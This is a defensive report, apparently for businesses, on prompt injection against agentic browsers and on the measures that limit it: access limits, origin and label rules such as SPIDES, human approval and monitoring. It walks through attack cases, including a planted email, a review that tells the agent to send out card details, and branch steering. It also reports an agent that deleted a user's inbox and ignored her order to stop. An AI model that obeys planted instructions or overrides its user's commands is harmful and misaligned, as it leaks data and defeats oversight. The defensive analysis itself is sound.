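Suppose a sales assistant asks an agent to update the customer database with new telephone numbers and addresses that customers have emailed. Google advertises a similar use. Still and Berschadski describe auto browse reading a Google Doc, creating a new sales opportunity in the customer's database, looking up company information and adding contacts. Now suppose a criminal sends the sales assistant an email that looks like a change of address but contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it.

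The table removes access one step at a time. Each row keeps the limits from the rows above it.

| Access left to the agent | What a hijacker could still do | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's whole signed-in browser | Forward email, share documents, copy or corrupt the database, act in other accounts | None |
| A separate profile, signed in only to email and the database | Email the customer list to a stranger, delete or falsify records | Tasks that use shared documents or other applications |
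| Only those two sites | Much the same, since email still provides a way out | Looking up company details on the web |
| The database only | Delete or falsify records, and leak data if the database can send messages | The employee has to find each request and pass it on |
| An account that can edit contact details for 40 assigned customers, with no exports, deletions or messages | Plant false contact details for those 40, or misreport what it has done | New customers, merged records and changes to deals |
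| A read-only account, with the agent drafting changes for the employee to enter | Suggest false changes or misreport existing records | Most of the time saved on typing |

Moving the agent to a separate profile removes a lot of risk with little lost work. Borah also recommends this, and would keep email, source code and the consoles that control a company's cloud services out of agent profiles. The site list is disappointing here because it stops the agent from visiting the attacker's website, but the attacker can still reach the agent through email if that remains available.

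Removing the agent's access to email takes away the easiest way for data to leave, but a planted instruction can still reach the agent if the employee pastes the customer's whole message into the chat. The instruction then becomes part of the user's own request, which the model is most likely to follow. Typing only the customer's name and the new number is safer. The agent may still read text written by outsiders in the database itself, such as notes submitted through a web form.

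Narrowing what the agent's account can reach does the most to limit damage within the database. If the database holds 20,000 customer records, limiting the agent to 40 cuts the number at risk by a factor of 500. Those 40 still matter, because finance staff often confirm a change of bank details by calling the number on file, and a criminal who has planted a false number could answer that call. The company should keep the number used for such checks in a field that the agent's account can't edit. Some databases don't offer permissions this fine, so the company has to choose between a wider account and a read-only one.

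The read-only account prevents direct damage to the database, but it also removes most of the reason for using an agent. An assistant who copies the agent's suggestions without checking them will still enter the attacker's number.

The two design rules lead to different conclusions about these steps. Under the Rule of Two, the agent with 40 customers falls into the same category as one with the employee's whole browser if it still reads text from strangers, because both can see and change private data. Meta would want supervision for both, although a hijack of the first would do far less harm. Under the privilege-drop rule, the narrower access is an improvement, but the agent should be limited further, to the one customer who wrote in. For this task, a sensible compromise is to use the narrow account and require supervision only for changes that could redirect money or deliveries, so the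 assistant doesn't have to approve every corrected telephone number.

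## Separation enforced by software: isolation, origin rules and information-flow control

Access limits control which sites an agent can use, but not what data it moves between permitted sites, such as from the customer database into an email. Browsers have long had a rule that stops one website from reading another's data, but it applies to the code on web pages, and an agent isn't part of any page.

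### The same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. All three have to match, so the http and https versions of a site count as different origins. The same-origin policy stops code on a page from one origin from reading data that belongs to another, so a games site in one tab can't read the bank statement in the next.

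Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the policy covers transfers by scripts. A person may still copy a figure from one tab to another, because they have chosen to do so. An agent can do the same without anyone choosing it. It reads a page, keeps the contents in its history and later types some of them into another site. No script has reached across origins, so the browser does not block the transfer.

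The researchers built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often this leads to leaks. It has mock pages with private data in ten categories, such as banking and insurance, and mock versions of five sites, such as Reddit and Google Forms, where a leak could reach other people. The agent did a harmless task on a private page and then another on one of the five mock sites, where the researchers had planted a request for the private data. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data.

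The researchers ran each commercial browser three times on each of the 50 combinations. Their results add up to leaks in 99 of 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5 and 92 of 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The injections were handwritten and didn't adapt to the browser's responses.

Leaks can also happen without an attacker. In one test, the researchers placed a private page in a frame inside another site's page and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to write a summary of everything visible into a text box on the outer page. It copied the private data into the box every time. When the agent visited the same kinds of pages one after the other, with no injection, it didn't leak.

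### Four ways for data to cross a boundary

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, describes the problem more generally. The security firm attacked several agentic browsers, which it doesn't name because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. It distinguishes four trust zones: the chat context, which holds the agent's conversation and working history; the outside servers that run the model; the websites the user visits, each a separate zone; and the wider internet, including attackers' pages. It then sorts unwanted movements of data into four classes:

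| Class | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the internet into the chat context | The agent reads a document with planted instructions |
| Context in | From the user's websites into the chat context | The agent reads private messages |
| Reverse context in | From the chat context into the user's websites | The agent signs the user in to an account |
| Context out | From the chat context to the internet | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

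Injection alone can make the agent give a false answer. Combined with context in and context out, it forms Willison's lethal trifecta. Reverse context in adds a danger that the trifecta leaves out. Trail of Bits got an agent to sign a user in to an attacker's account without the user noticing. An employee who kept working in that account would give the attacker whatever they typed.

In the short term, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins, which is how OpenAI's built-in browser works by default. The firm concedes that this removes much of the convenience that makes people want an agentic browser. For the longer term, it recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

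### Rules based on where data came from

Under Trail of Bits' proposed rule, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. With an empty list, the agent may contact any site. With one origin on the list, it may contact only that origin. With two or more, it may contact no site, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

This rule would stop a planted page from sending data to another site, but it would also stop a lot of ordinary work. An agent that had read prices from two suppliers couldn't then place an order with either. Trail of Bits doesn't report a test of the rule.

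Wang and colleagues propose a looser version called SOPGuard, which works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with the page's origin as its label.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as an average of several figures, the model identifies the stored items it used. The software gives the result all of their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, the software compares the labels on the text with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user.

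Handwritten injections against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 had caused leaks in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. After the researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the rate fell to zero in every setting of the original benchmark. The agent's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed (on the Mind2Web benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4's score went from 32.8% to 32.4%), and tasks took 2% to 6% longer.

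The weak point is the second step, because the model decides which labels apply. The check in the third step is deterministic, but it relies on those labels, which may be wrong. When the researchers planted text that also tried to mislead the model about its sources, the leak rate rose slightly above zero. Giving every new item the labels of all the pages in the agent's history would have avoided this, but users would then face many needless warnings.

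Google chose a different compromise for Chrome, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). For each task, a gating function decides which origins the agent may only read and which it may also click and type in. The browser does not send the model content from any other origin, such as an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site. The agent can send data it has read only to origins where it may type.

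A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. It receives a description of the action but not the raw page, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it directly. Ordinary software also checks any web address the main model writes and allows only known public ones, which makes it harder to leak data inside an address.

Chrome's design lets an agent collect ingredients on one site and fill a basket on another without asking about each transfer. But if a task needs both the customer database and webmail, the origin rule will permit both and won't stop a hijacked agent from moving records between them. The remaining safeguard is the critic, a model that can make mistakes.

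A variant of the critic also decides whether a new origin is relevant, so Chrome relies partly on a model to set the limits that the browser enforces. Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the origins where the agent may type. Google gave no attack success rates, so a buyer can't tell how much protection these layers add.

### Deciding before reading

In another family of designs, the agent makes the important decisions before it reads any text an attacker might have written. Willison described an early version, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead, and ordinary software passes results between the two as named placeholders. The privileged model can therefore use an address from an email without reading the email.

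*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of six patterns. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The strictest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. In another, a separate model looks at each file in a folder and returns only whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file can make the model count that file as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

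In the plan-then-execute example, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their manager. Before it opens the calendar, the agent commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager. A planted calendar entry therefore can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model writes a short program for the whole task, and an interpreter runs it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL also attaches labels called capabilities to data from untrusted sources, and its security policies check these labels before a tool runs. A policy might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's message. This works when each tool has a clear purpose, such as sending an email, but in a browser the same "click" command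 may open a help page or delete an account.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the planning part of CaMeL to agents that work from the screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it must write branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo, a simpler benchmark where agents use tools like calendars and email directly.

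The researchers report that their system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defence, and it counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109, or 28%. Most businesses would find that too low, although the researchers expect better planners to raise it.

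The fixed plan prevented attackers from adding new actions, but they could still choose which planned actions the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They had left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to apply to bare clicks. The extra checks they tried instead didn't reliably stop branch steering.

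An agent completes more tasks if it can see everything on the page except text written by outsiders. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted text with labelled boxes. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a box but may receive only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a set list. On 100 tasks across ten mock websites, three agents did about as well with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate attack test, none of the planted instructions succeeded. However, a date or a number can still be false, and the masking doesn't restrict where the agent sends private data.

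### How SPIDES labels a page

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would move it where its label forbids. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to browser agents. Most of the team works at Microsoft.

Each part of a page gets two labels. An integrity label records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, so a shop would mark its prices as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. A reader label specifies whether everyone may see the content or only the user and certain sites. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust to supply these labels. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

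The agent's context (everything it has read so far) also has a label, which starts as trusted and public. If showing the agent a piece of text would make that label stricter, SPIDES shows a placeholder instead. The agent can send the placeholder to a quarantined model, whose answer is also hidden from the agent. The agent can also request the text itself, but then its context takes on the text's restrictions and keeps them.

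Before each action, ordinary software applies two tests. The first requires that neither the context nor the data in the action contains anything untrusted. The second requires that the site receiving the data belongs to

*R*(context) ∩ *R*(data)

where *R* is the set of permitted readers. The tests an action must pass depend on what it could do:

- Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site must pass the first test, because these actions may use the employee's account.
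- The same actions on an untrusted site need to pass only one of the two tests, as does typing into any site without submitting.
- The agent may always look at a page, but it may never run its own code.

If an action fails, SPIDES asks the user to approve it, except that it always blocks code.

### A planted review and a refused email

The paper illustrates the labels with a shop page that shows a price, a customer's review and saved card details. Suppose an employee asks the agent to read the latest review and email the supplier if the review mentions a fault. The employee has accounts with the shop and a webmail service, so both sites are on the trusted list.

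1. The employee's request is trusted and public, and so is the agent's context.
2. The agent opens the product page. It sees the price, but SPIDES hides the review because it is untrusted, and the card details because only the employee and the shop may read them.
3. The agent needs the reviewer's words to describe the fault, so it asks to see the review. Its context becomes untrusted.
4. The review contains an instruction to email the card details to a stranger. Suppose the model obeys and asks to see the card details. SPIDES shows them, but now the only permitted readers of anything in the context are the employee and the shop.
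5. The agent tries to open webmail. That counts as an action on a trusted site, and it fails the first test because the context is untrusted. SPIDES stops the agent and asks the employee, who refuses, so no message leaves.

If the instruction had sent the agent to the attacker's website, the action would have failed both tests, because the context is untrusted and that website isn't a permitted reader. The software stopped the leak even though the model followed the attacker's instructions throughout.

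However, an honest email about the fault would have triggered the same approval request, because it would also depend on an untrusted review. SPIDES can detect that a stranger's words may have influenced an action, but it can't determine whether the influence was harmful, so the employee has to judge that.

### Results on MicroNet

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 mock websites with 470 pages. MicroNet has 56 legitimate tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are meant to leak data and half to make the agent do something harmful in the user's account. The attacker plants an instruction in 50 of the attacks and false data in the other six.

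To test a worst case, the researchers replaced the model's choice of action with the attacker's once a planted instruction reached the main model. The rates without a defence therefore show what happens if a model's own resistance fails completely, and are much higher than a company should expect from current models.

The table gives the range across five models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Some ranges combine figures that the researchers reported separately for different kinds of task and attack.

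| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2–91.1% | 57.5–95.7% |
| SOPGuard | 58.2–93.2% | 53.2–73.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 42.9–67.5% | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 67.1–86.1% | 0% |

SOPGuard does far worse against MicroNet's attacks than in its own benchmark because it only checks data that moves between sites, and 26 of MicroNet's attacks take place entirely on one site. Untrusted Content Masking stopped every planted instruction, but attacks that used false data still succeeded 43% to 63% of the time.

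SPIDES's effect on task completion depends on the model. Completion fell from 91.1% to 86.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 88.2% to 77.2% for Terra. For Opus 5.5 it rose from 58.2% to 67.1%, partly because Anthropic's safety filters had been blocking tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from the main model. Tasks that don't trigger those filters are unlikely to show the same gain. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

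These results also depend on users' approval decisions. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers approved every request in the legitimate tasks. For the attacks, they assumed a user who refused every request that an attacker had influenced, so the zero depends on that user's perfect judgment as well as on the software.

### What the guarantees leave out

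SPIDES guarantees that every consequential action depends only on trusted data unless a person approves the action. It also guarantees that private data reaches only its permitted readers unless a person approves the transfer or no untrusted text influenced it. Because of this last exception, SPIDES doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misunderstands a request and tries to send a contract to the wrong customer, SPIDES will allow it as long as nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context.

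The guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the model's output, but they assume that the browser, the websites and the software around the model have no exploitable flaws. A flaw like ShadowPrompt would defeat SPIDES, because it passes off an attacker's prompt as the user's, and SPIDES treats the user's words as trusted.

**Attacks within one site.** In one MicroNet attack, a private message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard raised no alarm and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped it from clicking "Save changes", and the attack failed every time.

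This protection depends on sites doing nothing consequential until the user submits something, but many online documents save every keystroke. If such a document is already open, belongs to the same site as the private data and is visible to an outsider, a hijacked agent could probably leak the data just by typing it there. The reader labels wouldn't prevent this, because they name whole sites and can't distinguish a colleague from a stranger who uses the same site.

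SPIDES allows the agent to pass a quarantined model's answer to the user, so an attacker who plants text in a review could make the agent report that a faulty product has no complaints. The agent would break no rule, and the employee would then order the product. The other designs have the same weakness because they control what the agent does but can't check whether what it reads is true. Employees still have to check the source before relying on an answer for anything important.

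SPIDES can fail when labels are wrong or missing. If a shop marks its reviews as trusted by mistake, the agent's context stays trusted after it reads a planted review, and SPIDES will let the agent act in the user's accounts and send private data anywhere. SPIDES also can't protect ordinary webmail until the operator adds labels. Because it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, a company that put webmail on its trusted list would have no protection from a planted email. If the company left webmail off the list, SPIDES would treat the whole inbox as public and let the agent send it to any site.

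Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 short rules were enough to mark all the untrusted areas on each site they labelled by hand, including GitLab and Booking.com. They also had a model infer the labels from a page's structure, with the text removed, and its labels largely matched those made by people. This would reduce the work of labelling, but a strict guarantee requires every label to be correct.

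*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect a system where agents pass work to one another, because an injection that one agent reads can influence what another does. A company that adds a protected browser agent to a chain of agents would need to track labels across the whole chain.

### What is available now

Of these designs, only Chrome's is part of a product that businesses can buy. The others are research code, most of it public. The version of SPIDES that the researchers tested is not a feature of Edge. A company can therefore get some separation between sites today, but not the labels that stopped every attack on MicroNet.

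Internal applications are the most practical place to start adding labels, because the company controls those pages and knows which fields outsiders can fill in. For public websites and webmail, the company has to wait for the operators to add labels or trust a model to infer them.

A company can also copy the main idea by splitting a task between two sessions. In the earlier example of updating customer records, one agent with no access to the database could read the customer's email and return only a telephone number. Ordinary software would check that the answer contained only digits and pass it to a second agent that had not seen the email. A criminal could still supply a false number, but the second agent would have no planted instruction to follow.

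## Human approval and monitoring

SPIDES scored perfectly on MicroNet under the assumption that the user refuses every request an attacker has influenced. Real employees approve some of those requests, so a company needs to know how many they approve and what it can still do after they approve one.

Approval pauses the agent before an action until a person allows or refuses it. Monitoring records what the agent does, and usually reveals a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. Data loss prevention blocks forbidden transfers immediately, without waiting for a person's decision.

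### What makes the agent ask

The model usually decides when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a browsing agent it released in July 2025, to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user checks the agent's work and tells it whether to continue. This control is probabilistic because the model may fail to recognise an action that needs approval.

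According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for approval before 91.0% of the actions that required it. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the counted failures weren't real. The rate was 100.0% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as those on shared documents, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

These are good results, but the model is old, and OpenAI reported them as protection against the agent's own mistakes. A hijacked agent may ask for approval less often, for example if the planted text claims that the user has already agreed. The newer GPT-6 Astra still caused some unintended outcomes in OpenAI's office tasks, although failures to ask for approval may not explain all of them.

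An employee can't ensure that an agent will ask for approval just by telling it to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Ordinary software can also trigger a request for human approval, as SPIDES does when an action fails its label tests. Berschadski says Chrome makes auto browse pause before it finalises a contract, submits a payment or sends a mass email. He doesn't explain how Chrome recognises a contract, which probably requires a model's judgement at some point. A cruder rule, such as pausing before every form submission, wouldn't require that judgement but would interrupt people far more often.

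ChatGPT agent also launched with a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking. The mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This kept the user at the screen but couldn't ensure that they paid attention.

### How well people judge the requests

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

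The researchers tested how much better people judge requests when they have more information. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
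| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw the full facts made far fewer mistakes than those who saw a plain prompt, but took at least twice as long. It is uncertain whether the arrangement of the facts also helps. After adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even on the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe requests. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, whereas nearly all requests in an office are harmless, so employees have less reason to be suspicious.

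Yan's study is closer to office work. Her 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that exceeded the user's request. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 actions, about eight seconds each.

Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have banned whole types of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the extra actions the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the extra actions.

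Some of these approvals were reasonable. Among participants who approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages, even though no attacker had disguised any of the actions.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The largest experiment on it, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), involved coding. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early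 in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and reading a computer command takes more skill than reading "send this file to this address". Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The 5% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a careful accounts clerk, but it suggests that the clerk's fiftieth approval of the day may get less attention than the first.

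The experiment also shows that a tired reviewer may add little to an automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They might have done better if auto mode had first removed the routine prompts, leaving far fewer to review. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that people do consider requests that require a real decision.

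*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives more support to human supervision. Its 22 participants each did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs, and watched recordings, which they could stop, of OpenAI's earlier agent Operator doing eight more. They avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. Avoidance of options that the site had ticked in advance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it.

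People supervising the agent often improved their results by stopping the task as soon as it did something unexpected. In an office, this would leave some work unfinished. They also tended to look only at what the agent had selected and miss the rest of the page. An hour-long session is weak evidence of how someone would supervise an agent after three months.

A manager can't find out how carefully staff supervise an agent just by asking them. In a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that in 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise face in a session.

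### What approval is worth

Approval stops a hijacked action only if the agent asks and the person refuses:

chance of stopping the action = chance the agent asks × chance the person refuses

If an agent asks for approval 91% of the time, as in OpenAI's test, and users refuse 45% of harmful actions, as with Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt, approval would stop about 41% of harmful actions. Asking every time would raise this to only 45%, but showing users the full facts and the consequence would raise it to 69%. These figures combine separate tests, so they are only an illustration, but they suggest that a buyer should look at what the approval screen shows as well as how reliably it appears.

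Good approvals take time. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, which at 33 seconds each comes to about a minute. That delay is acceptable if the agent saves ten minutes of typing, but not if it saves two. In a 48-person experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate steps, instead of only at the end, cut task completion time by 13.54%.

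A company should therefore require approval only for a few consequential actions and make each request easy to judge. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

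Vendors are moving towards fewer human approvals. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A company whose policy assumes that an employee approves each action should check that this is still true.

### What a log needs

Monitoring depends on records good enough to reconstruct what happened. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. For OpenAI's resignation attack, a useful log would hold:

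| Record | In the resignation attack | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Draft an out-of-office reply | What the employee wanted |
| Content read | The attacker's email | Where the instruction came from |
| Model output | Commands to write and send a letter | When the agent left its task |
| Actions and approvals | A sent message, and whether anyone approved it | Whether a safeguard failed |
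| Destination | The chief executive | Whom to contact |

An ordinary mail log would contain only the sent message and its recipient, so the employee would appear to have resigned. Without a record of what the agent had read, an investigator might work out that the agent went wrong but not which email to delete, and the next agent to open the inbox could follow the same instruction.

A log this complete is also a new store of confidential material, because it copies every contract and message the agent opens. The company has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. It should keep the log where neither the agent nor the employee's account can alter it.

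### Telling the agent from the employee

The agent shares the employee's session cookie, device and network connection, so a website or network filter receives much the same request whether the employee or the agent clicked.

Eshed (2026), in *LayerX Announces The First Dedicated Solution for Agentic Browser Protection*, says that external security tools can't detect whether a person or an agent logged in or uploaded data. He also says that tools that inspect web pages miss the sidebar because it isn't part of the page. Eshed runs LayerX, which sells a product that he says can distinguish agents from people and apply separate rules to the agent. He offers no test results for the product, but his description of the problem fits the way session cookies work.

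Browser makers are better placed to solve this because their own software carries out the model's commands. Berschadski says employees can follow the agent through a work log that auto browse keeps in the browser tab and through Chrome's history, which marks the background pages an agent has visited. A security team would need these records for every employee in one place. A preview feature in Edge that runs other companies' agents under their own identities could also make attribution easier.

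A company can give the agent its own account in the customer database without waiting for these features. The database's normal log will then show which edits came from that account. This works only if employees don't use the account themselves.

### Why failed calls matter

David C also recommends watching for failed calls to tools and other software, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may reveal it while it is still harmless. For a browser agent, these failures might include attempts to open a site that isn't on the allowlist or to export records from an account without export permission. An agent whose job is to update telephone numbers has no reason to export records, so even one refused attempt is worth investigating.

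Access limits make this kind of monitoring more useful. An agent with the employee's full authority can do almost anything an attacker wants without being refused, so its log may contain no failures.

Some attackers will leave no failed calls because they can practise on their own copy of the product. They can't fully rehearse against a company's private site lists and account permissions, so they may still make some mistakes there. Failed calls also help only if someone responds to them. Australia's Medicare portal refused some of the OpenAI agent's requests, but the refusals didn't alert the government.

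Software can respond faster than a security team. In Claude Code, auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar rule in a browser could stop the agent and alert the security team, instead of handing the decision to an employee who may approve the next attempt.

### What data loss prevention can catch

Berschadski says that Chrome Enterprise Premium, a version of Chrome for businesses, inspects agents' data flows in real time and blocks unauthorised transfers of sensitive data to public AI models. He gives no figures for how many transfers it catches or how often it blocks legitimate work.

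Data loss prevention works best on data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers or documents that the company has labelled confidential. A hijacked agent might get round it by rewording the text or sending it in pieces. The software would also miss a resignation letter or a false telephone number, because neither contains company secrets. In the auditor example, a rule that checks only the recipient would allow the transfer. A rule against sending invoice rows outside the company would block it, but might also block the next legitimate invoice.

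### An edited record and a sent file

Suppose a hijacked agent changes a customer's delivery address at 10:00, and the company's next parcel to that customer leaves at 16:00. The database keeps old versions of each record. If someone notices the change at 15:00 and restores the address in ten minutes, the company loses only a little staff time. If they notice at 17:00, the address is still easy to restore, but the parcel is already on its way to the criminal and may be hard to recover.

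Monitoring can prevent the main harm only if

detection time + repair time < time until the harm becomes permanent

The company has six hours for the parcel, so an hourly check would be enough, but a daily check at 17:00 would be too late. A weekly check would do for a note that nobody will read until next month's sales meeting. A company can therefore decide how often to review the log by asking when somebody will next rely on the record.

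If the agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the recipient can copy it within seconds, so even an alarm after one minute is too late to keep the list secret. Only prevention helps, through human approval, data loss prevention or removing the agent's ability to send files. Because people approve a substantial share of unsafe requests, removing that ability is the safest choice when a single leak would be intolerable.

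Detection still limits the harm that follows. If the agent sends one file a minute and has 40 to send, stopping it after five minutes protects 35 of them. Detection also lets the company change any passwords in the lost files and warn affected customers sooner.

Some actions fall between these two cases, and a company can often make them easier to undo. It could have its mail server hold the agent's external messages for 15 minutes, which gives someone time to cancel them. Sharing a link instead of an attachment lets the company withdraw access, although this doesn't help if the recipient has already downloaded the file. The company can recover deleted records only if it keeps copies that the agent's account can't reach.

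### Responding to a hijack

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a person overseeing an agent must be able to pause it, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. For a browser agent in an employee's accounts, a sensible order is:

1. Stop the agent with a control in the browser or the administrator's console. Typing "stop" into the chat depends on the model obeying, which failed in the case of the deleted inbox.
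2. End the agent's sessions on every site it could use. A new password may not be enough, because some sites accept an old session cookie until it expires.
3. Save the logs and browser history before anyone clears them.
4. Find the planted text, remove it, and check which other agents have read it.
5. Restore the records that the agent changed, and contact anyone who received its messages or files.

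The same paper recommends judging oversight by how well people detect problems, how they intervene, how long they take and how well they recover, rather than by whether an approval button exists. A company can test this by planting a harmless instruction in a trial mailbox, letting an agent act on it, and timing how long staff take to notice the changed record and restore it. If they take two days, monitoring won't protect any record that somebody relies on before then.

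## Criteria of adequacy, applied to three business uses

A drill can show how quickly staff notice a changed record, but a company also has to judge whether its restrictions as a whole are adequate. They are adequate for a particular use if the remaining risk is within the company's risk tolerance for that use. An analyst who calls them adequate needs evidence of this from before anything goes wrong. A year without a successful attack is weak evidence, because a company that should expect one successful attack every five years has about an 82% chance of avoiding one in any given year. That chance is the same even if a single successful attack would ruin the company.

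### What official and professional bodies ask for

The most precise requirements are in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It has 13 principles, which ETSI (2025) divides into 72 items that an organisation can track. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and David C later used that version to organise his advice on prompt injection. It became a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025.

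A company that deploys an agentic browser is a "system operator" in ETSI's terms. ETSI's standard requires system operators to give the AI system only the permissions it needs to function, test it before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and test a plan for handling incidents. If the company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, it must also verify the technical measures that make the oversight work.

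ETSI doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate. It lets system operators choose controls according to their cost and the company's own risk tolerance, and warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place.

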